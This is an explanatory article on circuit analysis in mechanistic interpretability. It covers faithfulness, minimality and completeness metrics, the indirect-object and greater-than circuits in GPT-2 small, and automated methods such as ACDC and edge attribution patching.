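# Circuits in neural networks: faithfulness, minimality and interpretability as criteria

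## What a circuit is and what is asked of it

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that someone proposes as the explanation for one thing the network does. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their answers by taking them apart. The field exists because training, not a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) inside a network, and it leaves no description of the method those numbers carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the job to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

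Researchers ask four things of a circuit. Run on its own, it should give the same answers as the whole network (faithfulness). It should have no unnecessary parts (minimality). It should contain every part the network uses for the task, including backups (completeness). And a person should be able to say, correctly, what the parts do and how they produce the answer (interpretability). Faithfulness, minimality and completeness have numerical scores. Interpretability mostly has none, even though it is the reason researchers look for circuits.

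### From features to components

The idea of a circuit began with research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the vision network InceptionV1 and made three claims they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of a network, features joined by weights form circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. A feature in their sense is a direction in a layer's activity (a weighted combination of its neurons, often just one) that responds to something a person can describe. One main example is a neuron that fires for a curved edge at a particular angle. The weights to it from an earlier, cruder curve detector form a five-by-five grid, where the strong positive weights lie along a curve of the same shape. Olah and colleagues then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked,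 and the result behaved much like the trained one.

Such a circuit is more or less readable because every node already has a description. But many neurons have no single description. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

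Work on language models mostly changed what counts as a node. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how a small language model picks the recipient of a gift in a sentence. They used the components of the network's architecture as nodes, and remarked that this made their circuits coarser than Olah's. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the same change across the field in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

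With Olah's nodes, interpretation came first. A component exists whether or not anyone can say what it does, so a researcher can find a circuit of components before interpreting it, and may never interpret it. Rai and colleagues accordingly treat localisation (finding which components matter) and interpretation (working out what each one does) as separate steps. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) makes the same distinction and uses "circuit discovery" only for the search.

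### A transformer as a graph

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers containing two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks) process each position separately. Finally, the model turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

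A component in this design does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its output to it. For layer *l*,

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + f(*l*),

where h is the vector at one position, a is what the layer's attention heads add and f is what its MLP adds. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have contributed. This sum has the name "residual stream". Elhage and colleagues point out that it does no processing of its own, and that the heads within a layer work independently: the attention output is simply the sum of what each head would add by itself.

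An edge is one component's contribution to another's input. For example, the input to a head in layer 9 is a sum, and one term of that sum is the output of a head in layer 2. Edges can skip layers because nothing in between has to pass the contribution on. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers often study, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. That makes 156 nodes and more than 11,000 edges between them. Some researchers divide the model more finely. Wang and colleagues use a separate node for each head at each token position, and others use single neurons as nodes.

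A circuit is a subgraph of a neural network's computational graph, consisting of some of its nodes and edges, that is proposed as the part responsible for a given task. In practice, a task is a set of prompts, called the task distribution, and evidence for the circuit applies only to prompts of that kind. These definitions remain somewhat loose. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) deliberately lets its definition of circuit discovery depend on the method.

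### Running a subgraph and scoring it

Comparing a circuit with the full network requires running the circuit. To do this, researchers keep the whole network but ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing each outside component's output with a value that carries no information about the task. Deleting the outside components does not work well, because training fitted the remaining components to inputs that include those outputs.

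- Zero ablation overwrites the output with 0.
- Mean ablation overwrites it with the component's average output over a set of reference prompts.
- Resample ablation overwrites it with the component's output on some other prompt, usually one altered so that the right answer changes.

Resample ablation uses activation patching, the technique of running a network on one input while inserting internal values recorded on another. Ablating a single edge works the same way, except that only one receiving component gets the substitute value and all the others still get the original.

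Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. Their reference prompts kept the grammar of the task sentences but used three unrelated names, so the averages preserved sentence structure but not the information about who gave what to whom. The choice of ablation can change the circuit found, as Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) showed in *Circuit Compositions* when they searched the same network with both mean and zero ablation and got circuits with notably different nodes.

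The score starts from a measure of performance, F. A common one is the logit difference. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged over many such sentences. Wang and colleagues call a circuit C faithful to the full model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Much later work uses a normalised version:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

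F(∅) is the corrupted baseline, the performance left when every component is ablated. A circuit that only matches this baseline scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the baseline 1 and the circuit 3.4, the score is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.8. Scores can exceed 1 because a network may contain components that make the right answer less likely, and a circuit may leave them out. F can also be a measure other than logit difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both task accuracy and the distance between the circuit's and the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

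A circuit is complete if it and the network still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both. Wang and colleagues require |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit C, where M is the whole network. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness test, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. A circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so researchers sample them or use a test that needs less computation. Chen and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and check whether the network can still do the task. If it can, the circuit has left something out.

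The meaning of minimality has changed over time. Wang and colleagues require that for every node *v* in a circuit, there is a set K of other nodes whose removal leaves a circuit in which *v* makes a large difference. Removing K first accounts for backup nodes, which make no difference until the nodes they back up are gone. Most later work measures only the circuit's size. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, counts the edges that remain, and Chen and colleagues divide that count by the number of edges in the whole graph.

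Minimality can mean different things, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes using a toy network of logic gates that outputs one of its two inputs. One component can do this alone, so no faithful circuit is smaller. A certain pair of other components can also do it, and removing either or both breaks the circuit, even though it is twice the size of the smallest one. A set of three components fails if any one is removed but works if two particular components are removed together, because those two cancel out.

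Wang's definition allows this last kind of padding. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván consider a node that does a task perfectly alongside two nodes that always output −1 and +1. The three nodes together pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and so does the useful node alone. But the useful node with only the −1 node fails the completeness test, and removing the −1 node makes it pass.

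Some lists of criteria include interpretability and others omit it. Wang and colleagues define circuit analysis as finding a subgraph that is "human-understandable and responsible for completing the task", but they score only faithfulness, completeness and minimality. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) evaluates interpretability alongside faithfulness and completeness, using crowdworkers' ratings of how interpretable the parts of its circuits were. The shorthand "faithful, minimal and interpretable" includes interpretability but omits completeness.

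A circuit with only ten components is still opaque if nobody can describe them. Researchers often use size as a proxy for interpretability, though, on the reasonable assumption that a person can follow ten components but not ten thousand.

### One example through every criterion

Wang and colleagues motivate completeness with two identical paths that feed into an OR. In the smallest version, the network copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The task is to output 1 when X is 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0, the value it would have if X were 0. The full network scores F(M) = 1 and the fully ablated one scores F(∅) = 0.

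| Circuit | Output when X = 1 | Faithfulness | Smallest faithful circuit? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| {A} | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| {B} | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| empty | 0 | 0 | no, not faithful | no |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful and has no part that can be removed without breaking it. But it is not complete, because removing A from the circuit drops the output to 0, while removing A from the network leaves the output at 1, since B is still there. Its incompleteness score is 1, the worst possible. {A, B} is trivially complete, since it is the whole network. It is not minimal by size, because {A} does equally well with half the parts, but it is minimal by Wang's test, because once B is gone, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0. The empty circuit is smaller than either, but it gives the wrong output.

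{A} and {B} also tie on every score, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. Mathematical work on whether the criteria determine a unique explanation starts from ties like this.

{A} has the simpler explanation, which is that the network copies X through A. That explanation wrongly implies that disabling A would break the network. The explanation for {A, B} needs one more clause but gives the correct prediction. In this example, the smaller circuit is as faithful as the larger one and easier to interpret, but its explanation of the network is less accurate.

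Trained networks do contain backup components. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over a function only after the heads that normally perform it have been knocked out, and in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function. Niels and Iván regard whether a good circuit must include such backups as a design decision with arguments on both sides. Inactive backups are unnecessary detail in an explanation of what the network ordinarily does, but omitting them is a serious mistake if the goal is to switch the behaviour off.

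Most discovery methods test a part of the network by corrupting it during a normal run, which makes redundant parts easy to miss. Suppose A and B each carry the answer when X = 1. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still carries the answer. But if we run the network with X = 0 and restore only A to its value for X = 1, the answer returns, which shows that A carries it too.

Chen and colleagues show that two ways of searching for a circuit can miss different edges. Their toy network adds the output of an AND gate to the output of an OR gate, each with two inputs. The smallest faithful circuit leaves out only one of the OR gate's inputs, while the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour leaves out only one of the AND gate's. They recover both gates and tell them apart by combining corrupting with restoring.

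The whole network is the opposite extreme from the empty circuit. It scores exactly 1 for faithfulness and is complete by definition, but it explains nothing because it is what needed explaining. Chang and Bergen (2025) make the same point in *Bigram Subnetworks*, noting that a full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

A circuit can easily be made faithful by making it larger, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. *MechRL* therefore compares circuits only at matched faithfulness, and checks that a random subgraph of the same size fails. Mondorf and colleagues search for a circuit that minimises a penalty for departing from the full model plus λ times the circuit's size. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the penalty for each added part. They state that they leave completeness out of the optimisation. *Evaluating Explanations*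 (2025) says that faithfulness, completeness and minimality are in tension, and that no circuit is guaranteed to satisfy all three.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The worry that a readable explanation may be untrue is older than research on language-model circuits. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that researchers in natural-language processing often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and it can be one without the other. They illustrated the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than none.

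Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

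In the circuits literature, "faithful" has the narrower meaning that a circuit reproduces the network's outputs under ablation. This is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity, the degree to which an explanation can mimic a model's decisions. They point out that tests of this type rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The OR network violates that assumption, since {A} and {A, B} agree on every input but compute differently.

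Unlike an outside imitation, a circuit is made of the network's own parts, with their trained weights, so a high score shows that those parts can do the job when everything around them is ablated. The score does not show that the network ordinarily does the job that way, and it does not measure whether a person's description of the parts is right.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard. The normalised score is one way to measure degrees of faithfulness.

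Their argument also applies to interpretability. When crowdworkers rate the parts of a circuit as easy to interpret, as they did for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the ratings measure plausibility. The definition of interpretability at the start of this section also requires the person's account to be correct. Testing that means checking the account against the network, for instance by having someone predict the effect of disabling a given part and then disabling it.

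## A circuit worked out by hand: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for gift sentences in GPT-2 small is one of the most studied. They located its components and explained what each one does, working by hand and choosing each experiment based on the results of the last. They then scored the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It did well on most of their tests but badly on the hardest one.

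### The task and the proposed algorithm

Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Its average probability for the right name was only 49%, because other words could also come next. The logit difference compares only the two names.

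A simple algorithm is enough for that choice:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Cross out any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. They count each head only at the token position where it matters, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When they tested the circuit, they ablated only heads and kept every MLP running, so strictly the circuit also includes all the MLPs.

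### Path patching

An attention head selects positions to read from and copies something from them. To select positions, it computes a vector called a query at the current position and another called a key at each position it could read. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position. The head then weights a third vector from each position, the value, by the attention to that position and adds the result to the residual stream. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one through its queries, its keys or its values.

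Activation patching shows whether a head matters but not which route its influence takes, because changing the head's output changes everything downstream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route, from a sender head to a chosen receiver. The receiver is either the final logits or the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, recording every head's output both times.
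2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the unrelated-names version and every other head held at its original output.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it respond normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

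Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head, but leaves routes through MLPs open. If the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, falls sharply, the path from the sender to the receiver carries information needed for the answer.

### From the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. With the logits as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counting from zero). Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these heads normally push the output away from the right answer. The researchers then used each set of heads as the receiver for the next search, and ended with seven classes of heads. The "S" in one of the class names stands for the subject, here John.

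| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and signal the repetition too |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, read that signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
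| Name Mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to a name and make it less likely |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over from the Name Movers when those are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the Name Movers copy whatever name they attend to. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81). Because that pattern might be particular to these sentences, the researchers also took the model's internal vector for a name, computed from the weights what a head would output if it attended to that name alone, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. The percentage of successes is the head's copy score. All three Name Movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored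 under 20%. With the sign of their output reversed, the negative heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reaches the same result using only the model's weights. It classifies all three Name Movers as name-copying heads and both Negative Name Movers as name-suppressing. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it also identifies 31 name-copying heads that earlier researchers had not labelled as movers. The ability to copy names is therefore not enough to show that a head belongs to the circuit, which also requires a causal test such as path patching.

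The S-Inhibition Heads got a more demanding test. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where in the sentence it first stood. To separate them, they built altered sentences in which one signal pointed to the wrong person, and patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. The baseline logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the name signal lowered it to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both gave −3.16, so that the model now chose "John" about as firmly as it had chosen "Mary". A simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

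logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. Most of the work is therefore done with a pointer, meaning that the heads share the location of "John" more than the word itself. This is about as good as the evidence for an interpretation gets in the study, because the description predicts how the answer will change and by how much.

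The evidence is weaker for the earliest heads. The Induction Heads belong to a known type, which detects that a token has occurred before and helps predict the token that followed it last time. Wang and colleagues confirmed on random token sequences that two of the four behave this way. In gift sentences, though, the circuit uses their output as a position signal, and they did not investigate how that works. They also list checks on the Duplicate Token Heads that they skipped for lack of time.

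### Backup heads

To see whether they had missed any Name Movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with the three heads still knocked out and found other heads now writing the answer. They classed the eight strongest that belonged to no other class as Backup Name Movers, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of these heads behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to "John".

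The backups explain only part of the recovery. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the negative head 10.7 on general text and found that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. That behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. In gift sentences the Name Movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads lower the logit for "Mary". Without the Name Movers, the negative heads have much less to suppress, so the logit difference partly recovers even without other heads replacing them. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads.

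Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors having backup components. Dropout cannot be the full explanation, since McDougall and colleagues report copy suppression in models trained without it. Compensation also occurs outside gift sentences. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text and found that later components often compensated for part of the lost effect. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes it overshot.

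This compensation makes both the Name Movers and their backups look unimportant when components are removed one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every single-component measurement of the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect with the Name Movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a true backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking they tried on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore seem to respond specifically to the loss of the Name Movers rather than to damage in general.

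### The scores

The 26-head circuit is fairly faithful. With every other head mean-ablated, its average logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46, where F(M) = 3.56.

That is 87% of the model's performance.

The completeness gap, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed a random set of heads, K, or a whole class of heads. But it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire score, when they searched greedily, adding one head at a time to K to make the gap as large as possible. One set found this way contained two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Such mixtures of classes had no obvious interpretation, so the test showed that the explanation was incomplete but not what was missing.

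For minimality, each head *v* needs some set K of other heads for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Take the S-Inhibition Head 7.9, and let K be the other three heads of its class. With K gone, the circuit scores 0.92 if 7.9 is present and 0.24 if it is not. The difference of 0.68 is 19% of the model's score. At the other extreme, the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 change the result from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1%. Every head reaches at least that 1%, but it is a low bar, particularly as Wang and colleagues could pick a favourable K for each head.

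A naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative heads and three heads with vaguer attention patterns, has a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. By this measure it does better than the full circuit of 26 heads, probably because the missing heads have opposite effects on the score. Removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its score to 4.07, while removing backups mostly lowers it. The faithfulness formula compares total scores, so it cannot detect omissions whose effects cancel.

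The 26-head circuit is more complete than the naive circuit on some tests but not all. After random or class-by-class knockouts, the naive circuit fails in many cases where the model still performs the task, and the 26-head circuit matches the model much better. When a greedy search chooses the knockouts, both circuits do about equally badly. The case for the larger circuit therefore depends on the random and class-by-class tests, along with the direct evidence that the backup heads exist.

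### Sentences built to confuse the model

If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause about the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

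The explanation correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but not its size. If the model followed the algorithm exactly, it would rule out both names and have none left to output, yet it still chose correctly in about three cases out of four. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also noticed the S-Inhibition Heads attending to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

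Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar prompts, and it outperformed the full model. With "Mary" appearing twice, the circuit's logit difference was 2.72 and the model's was 2.12. With "Mary" appearing three times, the figures were 3.17 and 1.23. The circuit does better because of how researchers run it. In ordinary gift sentences, only the second "John" matters as an input to the duplicate-detecting heads, so researchers keep the paths from that token and ablate the paths from the others. On the new prompts, the full model has to process the repetition of both names, but the ablation leaves the circuit with only the repetition of "John", which points to "Mary" as the answer.

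When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the same heads with some additional connections, even though the three-step explanation did not hold for those prompts.

The explanation also has gaps within the original task. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand what produces the S-Inhibition Heads' attention patterns or what the MLPs contribute. Knocking out the first MLP alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. Knocking out any single later MLP does little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, and the explanation does not cover what they do collectively.

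### Two other circuits found by hand

Another hand analysis of GPT-2 small centres on MLPs. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is any number above 32. The model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on such numbers than on the rest. Using path patching, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads pass the start year to the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. When only this circuit carried the true start year and every other path carried one ending in 01, the margin was 72.7 points. When they swapped the two years, it was −36.6 points.

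Hanna and colleagues also tested the components' roles by translating each component's output into scores for tokens. The heads' outputs peaked at the start year, and those of MLPs 9 and 10 favoured exactly the years after it. It is less clear how the MLPs make the comparison. No single neuron in MLP 10 does it, but adding together the outputs of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version. The model's internal vectors for years lie in numerical order, but this order may not explain the comparison, since ablating the directions that carry it barely changed the model's performance. They could not rule out that the MLPs look up memorised answers.

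The circuit did explain a mistake. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should choose a number smaller than 32. It chooses a larger one, and Hanna and colleagues traced this to the same circuit activating when it should not.

The docstring circuit comes from a much smaller model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The task is to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. With only eight heads running normally, the model picked the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. One of the eight heads carries information forward from the preceding tokens in the function's definition, and acts as an induction head in the documentation. A table giving each head one role, like the one for gift sentences, would leave out one of these roles.

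### Objections to the formulas

One problem with the faithfulness formula is that omissions can cancel out, as they do in the naive circuit. Niels and Iván also object that the score depends on the ablation method. If part of a network always outputs the same non-zero number, setting that output to zero can ruin the result, while replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing. A circuit that omits this part can therefore look unfaithful under the first method and perfectly faithful under the second.

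They object that the completeness formula only removes components, so it cannot detect whether adding one would improve the circuit, as one would expect a completeness test to do. A bad score doesn't show what to add, which was the problem Wang and colleagues faced after their greedy search.

Minimality has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how finely one draws the graph. The two cancelling nodes that always output −1 and +1 both pass the test, but they fail it when drawn as a single node. Niels and Iván conclude that the test should consider every group of nodes, not just every node, which for 26 heads again means millions of combinations. Drawing the graph in edges can also reveal unnecessary connections that testing whole heads would miss. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) could delete about 20% of the edges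 in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Later researchers have tended to answer these objections by changing the tests. Chen and colleagues prefer to knock out the whole circuit at once because they consider a small sample of sets K unreliable. But when Shi and colleagues ablated by substituting values from altered prompts, knocking out the indirect-object circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model, so the amount of damage doesn't reliably show what a circuit contains. Gong and colleagues keep the original formula and use their ranking to choose what to add. On a circuit without its backups, this lowered the incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

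Completeness may not always be worth this effort. Chen and colleagues concede that their more complete circuits are about as faithful as ordinary ones, which makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage. I expect the advantage to show only when someone intervenes on the model, for example by disabling the Name Movers to try to stop the behaviour.

### How far one case reaches

Wang and colleagues compare their study to work on model organisms in biology, where close study of one species reveals things that also exist elsewhere. A single case was enough to show that a language model can contain backup heads and heads that work against the right answer, and researchers then knew to look for them in other models. But one case cannot show how often behaviours have explanations this tidy, especially as Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has a simple algorithm.

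A single case also doesn't establish what the circuit is for. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in GPT-2 medium and concludes that part of it is a general procedure for copying one item from a list of candidates. The name "indirect object identification" therefore describes the prompts, but perhaps not the computation. The circuits also differ in that the negative head in GPT-2 medium seems to target the wrong name specifically, whereas those in GPT-2 small attend to all names.

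Indirect object identification requires far fewer components than GPT-2 small uses for it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes a model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs that solves the task perfectly when trained only on that task. GPT-2 small was trained to predict text in general, and the 26 heads in its circuit include some that serve other purposes and some that duplicate one another. The smallest mechanism that can do a task may therefore be quite different from the one a trained model uses.

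## What automated search optimises and what it leaves to people

Wang and colleagues chose each experiment by hand, based on the one before. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that several such studies had followed. First, researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a measure of how well the model performs. Second, they decide what will count as a node. Third, they repeatedly patch activations to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. They repeat the process with different prompts or finer nodes until they are satisfied with their explanation of the components.

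Conmy and colleagues automated only the third step. In their account, the researcher still has to explain the surviving nodes afterwards. Later algorithms mostly automate the same step. They differ in how they choose which edges to keep, but they all search for a circuit with few edges that closely matches the model.

### ACDC: one edge at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it goes through the incoming edges in turn:

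1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as a gift sentence with three unrelated names.
2. Run the circuit and compare its next-token probabilities with the full model's.
3. If the match has worsened by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

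KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P(t) is the full model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. If G is the full model, H the circuit so far and H′ the circuit without the edge under test, ACDC deletes the edge when

KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only "Mary" and "John" are possible, that the full model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and that τ is 0.01. The circuit so far gives 0.85 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.011. Without a certain edge it gives 0.84 and 0.16, a divergence of 0.015. The rise of 0.004 is below τ, so ACDC deletes the edge. Without the next edge, the circuit would give 0.75 and 0.25, a divergence of 0.072. The rise of 0.057 is above τ, so ACDC keeps that edge.

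The threshold applies to each deletion, not to the total, so a hundred deletions that each add 0.009 to the divergence would all pass and together add 0.9. The order of testing can also matter. In the OR network from earlier, ACDC deletes the edge from A or B, whichever it tests first, and then has to keep the other, so it returns a faithful circuit that omits the backup. Conmy and colleagues report one task on which the order changed their results.

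They preferred KL divergence to the logit difference because a search can push the logit difference far above the full model's. When they searched for the highest logit difference on gift sentences, some small circuits exceeded 15, while the full model scored about 4. Trying to match the model's logit difference was unstable, and in one run the circuit's score swung between 1.5 and 5.0.

In their best-known result, on the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. The total is higher than the 11,000 given earlier because each head's query, key and value inputs get separate edges. All 68 were among the 262 edges of the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

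ACDC did much less well with other settings. Conmy and colleagues tried many thresholds and measured how well it separated the hand-found edges from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. On the greater-than task it scored 0.853 with KL divergence but 0.461 with the task's own measure, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The 68-edge circuit was a good result, but it came from a run with the task's own measure, which was unreliable overall.

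On gift sentences, an ACDC run with 50 prompts from a single template found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang's circuit, but missed the Negative Name Movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included previously undocumented heads. When the search maximised the logit difference, it never found the negative heads at any threshold, which makes sense because removing them increases that difference.

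### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge it tests. In the experiments of *MechRL*, it needed between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per task, on a model that is tiny by current standards. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from calculus. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), runs the model once on the original prompt and once on the corrupted one, then makes one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss L (a number that is higher when the model does the task worse) responds to a small change in each node's input. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

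score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input to v),

where z is the output of u on the original prompt and z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt. In other words, the score multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the loss's sensitivity to that change. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top k. The cost is three passes for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

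On the small docstring model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects of patching each edge (R² = 0.27). EAP tended to overestimate the effects. Even so, it recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which they called surprising. They also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

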